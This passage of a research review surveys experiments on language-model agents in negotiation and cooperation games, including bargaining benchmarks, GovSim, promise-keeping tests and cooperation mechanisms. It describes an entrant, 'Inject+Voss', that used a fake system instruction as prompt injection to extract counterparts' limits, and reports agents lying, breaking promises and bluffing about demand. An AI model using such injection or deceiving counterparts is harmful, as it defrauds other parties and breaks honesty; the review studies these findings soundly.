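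Vaccaro and colleagues compare their finding with Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980, in which programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and "nice" programs, those that were never the first to defect, scored well. Those programs exchanged no words, whereas warmth in the MIT competition was mainly about how an agent talked. "Therapist 2.0" combined this warmth with instructions to extract as much as possible.

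Tone may affect language models because they learn from human writing, in which people are often more willing to deal with someone pleasant, and because companies then train them to be agreeable. The advantage of warmth may therefore be specific to current models, and might disappear against an agent trained to ignore tone. Whatever the cause, a principal whose counterparts use ordinary language models still benefits from the extra deals.

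### Tactics made for software

Some entrants exploited weaknesses that human negotiators don't have. An agent called "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, which is text in a message that the receiving model wrongly treats as an instruction. According to MIT Sloan, the agent sent what looked like a system instruction asking the other side to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. The agent added that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible".

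A counterpart that complied had more or less revealed its reservation value. If it later made a worse offer than those it had listed, "Inject+Voss" asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss. In the bicycle example, a seller who learned that the buyer would pay $60 could ask for $59 and refuse to go lower. The theoretical results on private information assume that each side can keep its limit secret, but an agent that answers such requests cannot.

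"Inject+Voss" was among the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. This lowered its overall ranking because the organisers had chosen to score impressions. In a single real sale, the victim might never notice what had happened.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation. Its prompt called for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, the agent analysed its role and goals, decided how much each issue mattered and set its walk-away point. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a prompt of this kind that also told the agent to estimate the other side's priorities and keep all its notes hidden. The agent using that prompt earned the most points in the contract scenarios, ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and left the second-best impression.

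These are individual successes, and the researchers did not test such tactics systematically. Preparation prompts may help newer models less, since many already reason before answering without being asked. Zhu and colleagues tested a more elaborate aid, with one module that tracks what both sides want and another that plans each round. It clearly increased the joint gains of several models, including GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Claude-Opus-4.5, but made no detectable difference for GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro or Grok-4.

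### How much of the surplus agents realise

Liang and Xu compared language models with a calculated equilibrium in a supply-chain problem. A seller can make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers the two equally likely. They have up to ten rounds to negotiate the order size and the total payment.

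The best order equals the average demand. If demand follows a bell curve with the standard deviation of 10 that the researchers set, a high-demand buyer's best order of 80 units yields average sales of about 76. Those sales bring in $4,560 and the order costs $2,400 to make, leaving a surplus of about $2,160. With a low-demand buyer, the best order creates a surplus of only about $960. A high-demand buyer therefore has a reason to pose as a low-demand one, since the seller would then expect less money. But to be convincing, it has to order fewer units, which reduces the surplus.

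The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs from the other's moves. If the buyer opens, the two types of buyer make different offers and the seller accepts at once. If the seller opens, it proposes terms that suit a high-demand buyer, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer in the second round. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average. The Myerson-Satterthwaite limit does not apply because the seller's cost is known and both types of buyer can gain from the trade.

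The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model played against a copy of itself:

| Models | Agreement rate | Average rounds | Efficiency | Efficiency after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship: GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier: GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
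| Baseline: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

The models nearly always agreed and usually chose good terms, and the stronger ones came close to the best possible contract. However, they took more than twice as many rounds as in equilibrium, and discounting reduces the value of a deal with each round. A deal in the third round keeps 81% of its value with a discount factor of 0.9, but only 16% with a factor of 0.4, the lowest in the experiment. Qwen3-Max realised 98.7% of the surplus before discounting but only 50.8% after it, because it took 3.75 rounds on average. Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older and cheaper model, settled faster and realised 79.3% after discounting.

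The discounted figures don't measure what a company would lose in practice. A round between two agents takes seconds, so delay does little harm unless each offer needs, for example, a manager's approval. Liang and Xu therefore treat discounting as a stress test. Still, both agents knew from their instructions exactly how fast each side's gains would shrink, so their slowness shows that they did not fully act on their goals.

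Sellers' opening offers caused part of the delay. They averaged 60.5 units, which is close to the midpoint between the two demand levels and a poor order for either type of buyer. In the equilibrium, the seller aims its first offer at the high-demand type and learns from the response. Buyers who opened did better. High-demand buyers asked for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6, so their offers revealed their types much as predicted.

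Buyers also used some of the deception the theory predicts. In a classification of the agents' reasoning, high-demand buyers posed as low-demand buyers in an average of 13.8% of turns, while low-demand buyers posed as another type in 1.3%. But high-demand buyers posed least often when delay hurt buyers most, which is the reverse of what the equilibrium requires. The agents' reasoning seems to reflect why a buyer might hide its demand, but not when doing so would benefit the buyer.

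The main experimental conditions explain only about 7% of the variation in efficiency, and model tier accounts for 66% of that explained share. Two negotiations under the same conditions could therefore still turn out very differently. The paper's experiments used only one basic problem and gave the agents its payoff formulas.

Zhu and colleagues compared models with 23 pairs of students, who negotiated a job offer with several issues at the end of a negotiation course at a leading American business school. The students realised 87.4% of the available surplus on average. GPT-5 negotiating with itself realised 96.0%, and Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4 also did significantly better than the students. Claude-Opus-4.5 (80.0%), GPT-4.1 (80.5%) and Gemini-2.5-Flash (75.4%) did significantly worse. With the modules for tracking interests and planning, no model did significantly worse than the students.

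The researchers chose the 13 models in this comparison from 326, partly by testing whether a model would walk away when no acceptable deal existed and whether it could complete this same job-offer case. The cases are adapted from standard teaching material, so a model may have read similar cases, or advice on solving them, during training. That would still help a principal with a similar problem, but the possibility makes the scores a less certain guide to how models would handle unfamiliar problems. The supply-chain equilibrium also appeared in a 2015 paper, but the sellers' opening offers show that the models did not simply reproduce it.

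### Who gets the larger share

Rubinstein's model predicts that the more patient side will get more, and in the supply-chain negotiations it did. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, the equilibrium gave the buyer about 13% of the surplus, but language-model buyers got 40%. When the buyer was the more patient side, the equilibrium gave it about 91%, but language-model buyers got 71%. All nine models divided the surplus more evenly than the equilibrium did. They may have learned a norm of fairness from human writing, or failed to calculate how strong their positions were.

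The split between buyer and seller also varied by company. When models played against themselves, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max had the most extreme split, with 91% going to the buyer.

Qwen3-Max took 91% of the surplus when it bought from its own copy, but cross-play shows that this was mostly because it concedes a lot as a seller. Against Gemini-3-Pro, it got 61% of the surplus as the buyer and 21% as the seller. Gemini-3-Pro split the surplus almost evenly with its own copy, but it was the strongest of the three flagship models when they played each other.

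Within a model family, the stronger model had an advantage. GPT-5.2 as a seller gave up 35% of the surplus to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini as a seller gave up 52% to GPT-5.2. Liang and Xu point to a similar advantage for stronger models in Anthropic's Project Deal, where all the agents were versions of Claude. Between models from different companies, strength did not reliably predict which got more, as the results for Qwen3-Max show. Yale University has announced an analysis of which of five leading models comes out ahead in 15,000 simulated negotiations. The announcement named neither the models nor the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026).

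A weaker agent can cost a buyer a small percentage of the price but a larger share of the surplus. In the retail negotiations that Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. On a $50 bicycle, that is $1, or 5% of the $20 surplus.

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5 bargain with the business students. In a negotiation over the price of a property, GPT-5 got an average of 60.3% of the surplus across 68 completed deals. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of its advantage may come from that role. In the seven-issue hiring case, where the researchers alternated the roles, students got 53.8% and GPT-5 got 46.2% across 40 deals. This difference was not statistically significant, but 40 deals could easily be too few to detect a real one.

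For this second case, the students had just received coaching on negotiations with several issues, and GPT-5 had the extra modules. The results support the claim that GPT-5 can bargain about as well as recently trained people. They are weaker evidence that it bargains better, because its only clear win came in one role and in a case where price was the only issue.

### Costly mistakes and lies

An agent that gets good terms on average may still accept a deal that its principal would have refused. In the supply-chain experiment, agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose money. The flagship models never accepted one when playing against themselves, and mid-tier models did so in 0.6% of negotiations. Among baseline models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for at least one side.

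The baseline models varied widely around their average. GPT-4o-mini made loss-making deals in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, but Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in only 2.9%. Of the three, only Gemini-2.5-Flash can reason through intermediate steps before it answers. But the other two are also the oldest models in the experiment, so Liang and Xu can't tell whether reasoning or general progress explains the difference.

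About four fifths of the errors came from buyers who overestimated their revenue, which they had to calculate while allowing for uncertain demand. Sellers only had to check that the payment covered their costs. Ordinary software can do both calculations, so a company could have it check every contract before its agent can accept.

A spending limit is even easier to check. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900, $400 over budget.

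Agents also lied to each other. In the cross-play negotiations of Zhu and colleagues, the lying rate was 39.9% for Gemini-3-Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 31.7% for Claude-Sonnet-4.5 and 11.3% for Grok-4. Lying was often more common when the agents negotiated only over price. For o4-mini-high, the rate rose from 6.4% in negotiations over several issues to 46.8% in price negotiations, and for Claude-Sonnet-4.5 from 23.3% to 50.4%. The researchers' explanation is that an agent arguing about a single price has to rely on claims about its costs or other offers, which the other side cannot check. Game theorists call such claims "cheap talk" and expect a rational listener to discount them.

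Lying seems to have brought only a small advantage. Agents that lied more than their opponents took a larger share of the surplus, but a one-unit difference in lie rate was associated with a gain of 3.2 percentage points. If the scale runs from 0 for never lying to 1 for always lying, the difference in lie rate between Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4 would correspond to less than one percentage point. Agents with better reputation scores than their opponents took a smaller share. Because the agents would not deal with each other again, a good reputation could not benefit them later.

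## Experiments that add or remove communication

In the bargaining experiments described above, the agents could talk throughout. When they reached a good deal, it may have depended on their messages, or one agent may have been able to find it without them. The clearest way to tell is to run the same game with the same models but no messages.

### A six-party negotiation

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2024) adapted a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate over a new sports complex. A company, SportCo, wants to build it, and a ministry would help to pay for it. The other parties include an environmental group, a tourism department and neighbouring cities. The six parties have to settle five issues, including the location, the size of the government grant and the compensation for the cities. Each issue has three to five options,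 which makes 720 possible deals.

Each agent has secret scores for the options and a secret threshold, the lowest total its party would accept. A deal succeeds if it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including SportCo and the ministry, which each have a veto. In one published transcript, SportCo's agent needed 55 points and had a proposal worth 58. To win over the ministry, it considered a location that would cut its total to 52. It then regained five points by lowering the cities' compensation, and proposed the resulting deal, worth 57.

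The agents speak for 24 turns in total, and each sees only the last six messages. SportCo then proposes a final deal, and software checks it against the thresholds. GPT-4 succeeded in 81% of games with the best prompt and 15% with the worst. GPT-3.5 succeeded in at most 20%. A simple program that changed a random deal to suit one party after another succeeded in 37%.

In other versions of the game, some agents had instructions to be greedy, meaning that they should get as much as possible while still aiming for a deal. A saboteur scored more if the talks failed than any deal could give it, and had instructions to isolate one of the other parties. GPT-4's success rates were:

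| Version of the game | Successful final deals |
|---|---|
| All six parties willing to compromise | 81% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project are greedy | 65% |
| One party that wants limits on the project is greedy | 57% |
| SportCo is greedy | 27% |
| All six parties are greedy | 26% |
| A saboteur chooses its own victim | 63% |
| A saboteur has an assigned victim | 58% |

A greedy agent did the most damage when it played SportCo, which makes the final proposal. The researchers presented the game as a test of cooperation, competition and negotiation, and GPT-4's 81% looked like evidence of skill at all three.

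### The same negotiation without messages

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested whether SportCo needed to hear from the other parties. In their communication-free baseline, SportCo's agent has the public description of the project and the parties, its own secret scores and a starting deal, but it receives no messages. In one version it reasons once and makes its final proposal. In the other it revises its proposal over six calls to the model, reading only its own earlier work. The software then checks the deal against everyone's thresholds as before.

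The table shows the share of games that ended in a deal acceptable to at least five parties. The first prompt told the agents to think about the others' preferences, choose a deal and plan ahead. The second also told them to calculate their scores for earlier proposals and to compare several candidate deals.

| Model and prompt | With messages | Alone, six calls | Alone, one call |
|---|---|---|---|
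| GPT-4o mini, first prompt | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini, second prompt | 70% | 30% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-32B, first prompt | 60% | succeeded | succeeded |
| Qwen2.5-32B, second prompt | 100% | 100% | not reported |

In three of the four rows, the agent did at least as well alone as with messages. The exception is GPT-4o mini with the second prompt, which succeeded in seven games out of ten with messages and three out of ten without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. Qwen gave the same output every time it worked alone, so each of its perfect scores counts as only one success. The samples are too small to show that messages make no difference, but they show that a model can often succeed without messages.

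According to the public description, the neighbouring cities fear for their tourism and want compensation, and the environmental group worries about dolphins. From this, SportCo can guess that the cities will reject zero compensation, and can propose $300 million instead of the maximum of $600 million. Abdelnabi and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agents guessed the other parties' favourite options correctly 61% of the time before anyone had spoken.

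The rules also have the software vote for the other five parties, so they can influence the result only by persuading SportCo to propose something else. Saboteurs did not lower GPT-4o mini's success rate, which was 70% when everyone was willing to compromise, 70% when the saboteur had an assigned victim, and 90% when it chose its own. García and colleagues suspect that SportCo's agent was mostly ignoring what the others said.

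In the main game, there is also little left to negotiate once SportCo has found an acceptable deal. García and colleagues corrected an error in the original count and found 77 acceptable deals. For 62 of them, no other deal would make one party better off without hurting another. But in one of the other games, this was true of only 34 of the 89 acceptable deals, so better bargaining could still have raised the joint gains.

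The earlier success rates therefore show that a model can infer a reasonable compromise from a description of the parties, but not that it can learn from the other side or change its position. In the journal version, which also tests GPT-4, Garcia and colleagues likewise conclude that an agent working alone can match the full group in many scenarios. Matching the group alone would be much harder in the bicycle sale, where the word "buyer" doesn't indicate whether the buyer would pay $45 or $60.

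### Fishing with and without discussion

In the sports-complex game, the agents only have to find acceptable terms. Sharing a resource is harder because each agent has an incentive to take more than its share. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) simulated this problem with GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Its fishery follows the same rules as the lake described earlier, with five agents and a stock of fish that doubles each month, up to 100 tonnes.

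At the start of each month, each agent privately decides how much to catch. The software carries out all five decisions at once and reports each agent's catch. The agents then talk freely before the stock doubles. If fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the fishery collapses and the game ends. Otherwise it runs for 12 months. Two more scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

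The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts all 12 months. Over 15 runs per model, five in each scenario, it was 53.3% for GPT-4o, 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus, 40% for GPT-4-turbo, 20% for Qwen-110B and 6.7% for GPT-4. No other model kept a resource going for the full year. In the fishery, eight of the 16 models took all 100 tonnes in the first month of every run. Communication could not have prevented these collapses, because the first discussion comes after the first catch.

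Piatti and colleagues measured the effect of discussion by removing it for the four models with survival rates above 10%. Without it, the share of individual decisions that took more than a sustainable amount rose by about 22 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. They concluded that communication was critical for cooperation. The effect on how long the resource lasted is much less clear. The next table gives the average number of months survived with and without discussion.

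| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 / 12.0 | 6.6 / 4.0 | 9.2 / 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 / 12.0 | 2.0 / 2.8 | 5.8 / 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 / 10.5 | 10.2 / 2.3 | 1.0 / 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 / 10.2 | 3.2 / 4.4 | 3.6 / 3.0 |

The resource lasted longer with discussion in five of the 12 comparisons and longer without it in another five. On average, removing discussion shortened survival by about a month, but this difference was not statistically significant. Each cell had so few runs that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and the large gaps for GPT-4o on the river and Claude 3 Opus on the pasture suggest that discussion sometimes had a large effect.

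The two measures can diverge because a lake survives some overfishing if the other agents hold back. Without discussion, 32% of GPT-4o's decisions in the fishery exceeded the sustainable level, and 0.4% did with it, but the fish lasted the full year in every run either way. Discussion can also make agents too cautious. In one transcript, after the group had caught 49 tonnes, an agent proposed limiting the monthly total to 40. The lake can replace 50, so under that limit the agents would catch 10 tonnes a month less than they sustainably could.

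A single added sentence preserved the shared resource more reliably than discussion did. The researchers told the agents how much each could take without shrinking the next month's stock if every agent took the same amount. They based this on "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. With GPT-4o agents, the resource then survived in all 15 runs, and the average catch in the fishery rose from 71 to 117 tonnes per agent, out of a possible 120. Across the models tested, the resource lasted four months longer on average.

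The agents could still overfish, so many of the original failures probably came from poor arithmetic or planning rather than greed. Because newer models are generally better at both arithmetic and planning, the 2024 survival rates are a poor guide to how current models would do.

In another test, a newcomer joined four established agents after three months, with instructions to make money and not to care about the lake's future. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less, although they had no way to punish it. Later work has given agents more power over the game. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), they can amend its rules.

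### One-sentence messages in simple games

GovSim combines arithmetic, planning and temptation, so it is hard to tell which of these discussion helps with. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) used much simpler games with only two actions, A and B. Pairs of agents played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. In half of the games, each agent wrote one non-binding sentence to the other before every round, and neither saw the other's sentence until both had written theirs.

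The researchers ran about 19,200 such games with four small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. They arranged the same four payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0 points) to make four types of game. In the prisoner's dilemma, B earns more points whatever the other agent does, and in Harmony, A does. The other two were the stag hunt and Snowdrift. In Snowdrift, each agent does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses.

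Messages increased the share of rounds in which both agents chose A by 26 to 30 percentage points in every game. That includes Harmony, where choosing A requires no sacrifice and an agent that understood the payoffs would do so without encouragement. The similar increase in the prisoner's dilemma, where A means cooperating, may therefore not mean that messages made the agents more willing to cooperate.

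The models' behaviour without messages explains much of this. Qwen and Granite agents switched between A and B every round in more than 80% of cases, whichever game they were playing. In Harmony, both agents often switched together, earning 5 points each in one round and nothing in the next. With messages, the average switching rate across all models and games fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. It fell by more than 70 percentage points for Qwen and Granite, but by 14.5 for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon.

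Talk therefore helped partly by breaking a bad habit. It may also have helped agents resist the temptation to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but the similar increase in Harmony makes it hard to tell how much. Stronger models may not have this habit and so may gain less from messages. The agents also had a selfish reason to cooperate. With these payoffs, as with the earlier ones, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half.

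### Whether agents keep their promises

The theory described earlier predicts that an agent will break a promise to cooperate when nobody can retaliate. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-round games. In each scenario, the agent read the rules, the action it had supposedly announced and the announcements of two to four other players. It then chose its real action in private.

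The agents did not do what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate was 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, 63.9% for GPT-5, 56.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, the lowest of the nine models.

This average includes many promises that no sensible agent would have made, because the researchers wrote the announcements themselves and covered every possible combination. In one game, each player gets $3 for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus $2 for each unit of its own effort. If the others have announced zero effort and the agent's assigned promise is 5, keeping it would cost the agent $10 and help nobody, so breaking it is harmless.

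The rate is more informative when it covers only cases where breaking the promise benefits the agent at the group's expense. Agents broke their promises in 38.4% of these cases. For example, suppose three players each have five tokens and promise to put them all in a shared pot, which grows by half before the players divide it equally. If everyone keeps the promise, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one player keeps its five tokens, it ends up with 10, while the other two get 5 each and the total falls from 22.5 to 20.

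The agents were more willing to break promises that the researchers classed as "win-win", where the agent gains and the group as a whole does no worse. They did so in 72.9% of the cases where it was possible. But that label assumes all the other players keep their word. In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets nothing, and each of the others gets $1 as long as somebody volunteers. If two of three players promise to volunteer, either can back out and gain $1 without hurting anyone. If both back out, all three lose $5. A group of agents that each broke "win-win" promises at that rate would often end up with no volunteer.

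GPT-5.1 then read the explanations for 20,428 broken promises and rated how aware each agent seemed of breaking its word. For most models, most explanations showed little or no sign of this awareness. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that agents usually pursue the payoff without reflection rather than setting out to deceive. But the explanations were brief, and an agent may leave out something it considered.

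The prompts told agents to maximise their payout and attached no penalty to breaking a promise, so an agent that broke one was following its instructions. An agent told to protect its principal's reputation might act differently. Agents may also treat promises they make themselves differently from promises assigned to them. Shi and colleagues expect agents to break both kinds, but they tested only assigned promises. Every scenario included announcements, so the experiment also cannot show whether communication makes agents cooperate more.

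Current models don't reliably treat their own announcements as binding. An agent's stated intention therefore gives the other side of a deal weak evidence of what the agent will do when its instructions reward it for doing something else.

### Agreement without conversation

Agents can also settle on a common choice without exchanging messages. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports a study in which Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and colleagues tested 10 models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families in groups of up to 1,000 agents. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. Agents then chose again one at a time, each after seeing what all the others had chosen. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no instruction to agree and no reward for doing so.

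Most models tended to choose whichever option was more popular, which can be enough to bring a whole group into agreement. Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold option X. If the next agent has a 60% chance of picking X, the split stays the same on average. If it has an 80% chance, the majority tends to grow, which makes later agents even more likely to pick X. The researchers call the strength of this pull the "majority force". Above a certain group size, agreement becomes extremely unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

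The choice had no consequences for the agents, so the study shows that these models copy a majority, but not whether they would cooperate when doing so leaves them worse off. Such cooperation is harder because the incentives differ. Suppose an agent meets a random member of the group and gets one point if both have chosen the same option. If a share *p* of the group chooses X and the rest choose Y, then choosing X yields *p* points on average and choosing Y yields 1 − *p*. Joining the majority is therefore always the better choice, and once everyone has chosen X, no agent gains by switching.

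A convention about which side of the road to drive on lasts once people have adopted it, because no one gains by driving on the other side. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains by defecting even if everyone else cooperates, so cooperation needs something more to last, such as retaliation or a fine.

Following the majority can also keep a group stuck on a bad choice. De Marzo told Öz that individually well-aligned agents can end up in collectively misaligned states "purely through conformity". Suppose agents earn two points for matching on Y and only one for matching on X, but everyone has already chosen X. An agent that switches to Y alone earns nothing. A message proposing that everyone switch could help, because all the agents would gain by following it and none would then want to switch back.

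## Experiments that give agents a ready-made institution

Promises don't remove the temptation to defect, so another group of experiments changes the rules of the game. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison in *CoopEval*. They put the same models into the same social dilemmas under four kinds of institution, which they call cooperation mechanisms. The agents could not talk to each other.

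### Four mechanisms and one theorem

Under repetition, the same agents play the game many times and see what the others did in earlier rounds. Under reputation, an agent meets a new partner each round and sees a record of that partner's past games. The basic record covers only the partner's own recent rounds. The extended record also shows what the partner's earlier opponents had done, and what their opponents did before that.

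Under mediation, agents can delegate their moves to a mediator, which announces in advance how it will act depending on how many agents delegate. Under contracting, agents can sign a contract that sets payments between them, which takes effect only if everyone signs.

Tewolde and colleagues unified known results into a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If a game has an outcome that every player strictly prefers to one of the game's equilibria, then under each mechanism the players can obtain the better payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, everyone would still want to follow their strategy at every point in the game, even after somebody has broken the plan. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round. The guarantee is weaker for the basic reputation record, because the equilibrium may rest on threats that nobody would want to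 carry out.

In each proof, everyone follows the good plan, and if anyone departs from it, everyone returns to the bad equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma in the experiments has the payoffs used earlier (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector). Another round follows with probability 0.8, and agents see the last three rounds. A defector gains one point now but can expect to lose at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points to retaliation over the next three rounds. As described earlier, the mediator makes cooperation worthwhile under mediation, and the payment to the victim does so under contracting.

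The theorem doesn't rule out bad outcomes. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism, because an agent that expects the others to defect, or to reject every contract, has no reason to act differently. Experiments are needed to show whether agents find the better equilibrium.

### How the mechanisms performed

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each agent to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

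Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played three games. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. If both start at 5, one gains by naming 4, the other then gains by naming 3, and so on until both name 2. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest with another, which decides whether to share the returns. The public goods game is a three-player shared pot like the one described earlier.

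For mediation and contracting, the agents also had to fill in the details. Each proposed a design in a fixed format, such as an amount that an agent pays or receives for each action. All of them then marked the proposals they approved of, and the one with the most approvals won. (Later experiments let agents write rules and contracts in open language.)

One of the paper's sample prompts shows a mediator that cooperates for its clients even if only one agent has delegated. This mediator would not sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent could decline to delegate, defect and earn 3 instead of 2. But in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the mediators the agents proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate.

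The next table shows the average payoffs in each game on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, basic record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
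| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Each mechanism raised the average, but the size of the increase varied widely even though the theorem covers them all. Contracting ranked above mediation almost entirely because of the public goods game, and repetition did best in the trust game. With only four games, the order of the top two could easily change.

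The averages also don't show which agents gained. In the public goods game, an agent earns 1 point if all agents defect and 1.5 if all cooperate. Under contracting, Qwen averaged 1.78 and Claude only 0.85, although Claude's result varied a lot between repeats. A principal with an agent like Claude would have done better without a contract. Contracts move payoffs between agents as well as raising the total, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under them.

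### Why the record of past behaviour helped so little

The low scores for reputation are surprising because online marketplaces rely on ratings and transaction histories. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that agents make better use of a mechanism when they can easily see how it changes their incentives, a property he calls strategic legibility. A contract puts a number on each action, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. A record of past games is harder to use, because the agent has to judge its partner from that record and then decide how to respond.

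Some of the results fit this explanation. Agents cooperated less when given the extended record than when given the basic one, though the extended record contains more useful information. In their written reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players 58% of the time under reputation, more than under any other mechanism. Agents defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, so an agent gained little by earning a good reputation.

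The mechanisms also differ in how they are enforced, however. Software enforces a signed contract and carries out a mediator's plan, whereas repetition and reputation work only if other agents respond as expected later. The experiment can't separate this explanation from legibility. A better test would present the same mechanism in a clearer and a more confusing form.

In a stag hunt that the researchers ran as a check, agents with the basic record averaged 4.96 points out of 5, compared with 4.33 under contracting and 3.67 with no mechanism. The record was evidently clear enough in a game where agents gain nothing by cheating a cooperative partner.

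Tewolde cautions that the study compared particular implementations rather than whole families of mechanisms. Reputation might work better if agents could first agree on what counts as bad behaviour, and some of the success of mediation and contracting may come from the voting procedure.

### Cooperating with a similar agent

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave agents a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a one-round prisoner's dilemma. The idea is that if two agents tend to decide alike, one that cooperates can expect the other to do the same.

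Suppose both agents are about to defect, and one considers cooperating instead. If the other would make the same switch with probability *b*, cooperating yields 2*b* points on average, compared with 1 for defecting, so switching is better if *b* is above 1/2. Kundu and colleagues turn this into a general definition of equilibrium. It matches the ordinary definition when *b* is 0 and leads identical agents to choose the best shared strategy when *b* is 1.

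Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists count an agent's own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do, while causal decision theorists disregard that evidence because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

Six of the nine models in the experiment, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They had switched completely to cooperation by somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, usually reasoning that it had no control over the other agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and never at 100%. GPT-4o seemed to choose largely at random.

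The agents paid little attention to where the score came from, so a score that was easy to read could still mislead them. In one test, five models were told that the researchers had calculated it from answers to moral questions, personality tests or a hard knowledge exam, or from random coin tosses and die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the random scores meant nothing, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score reached 100%. Three models in the earlier test also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

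Scores based on real answers had mixed effects. When the researchers measured how often two models gave the same answers, the agents realised 73% of the possible gain from cooperation if the questions were about morality, but only 2% if they came from the knowledge exam. When models judged the similarity themselves from another model's answers, explanations or both, the agents realised between 40% and 80% of the possible gain. The models tended to overestimate how alike they were, particularly after reading explanations.

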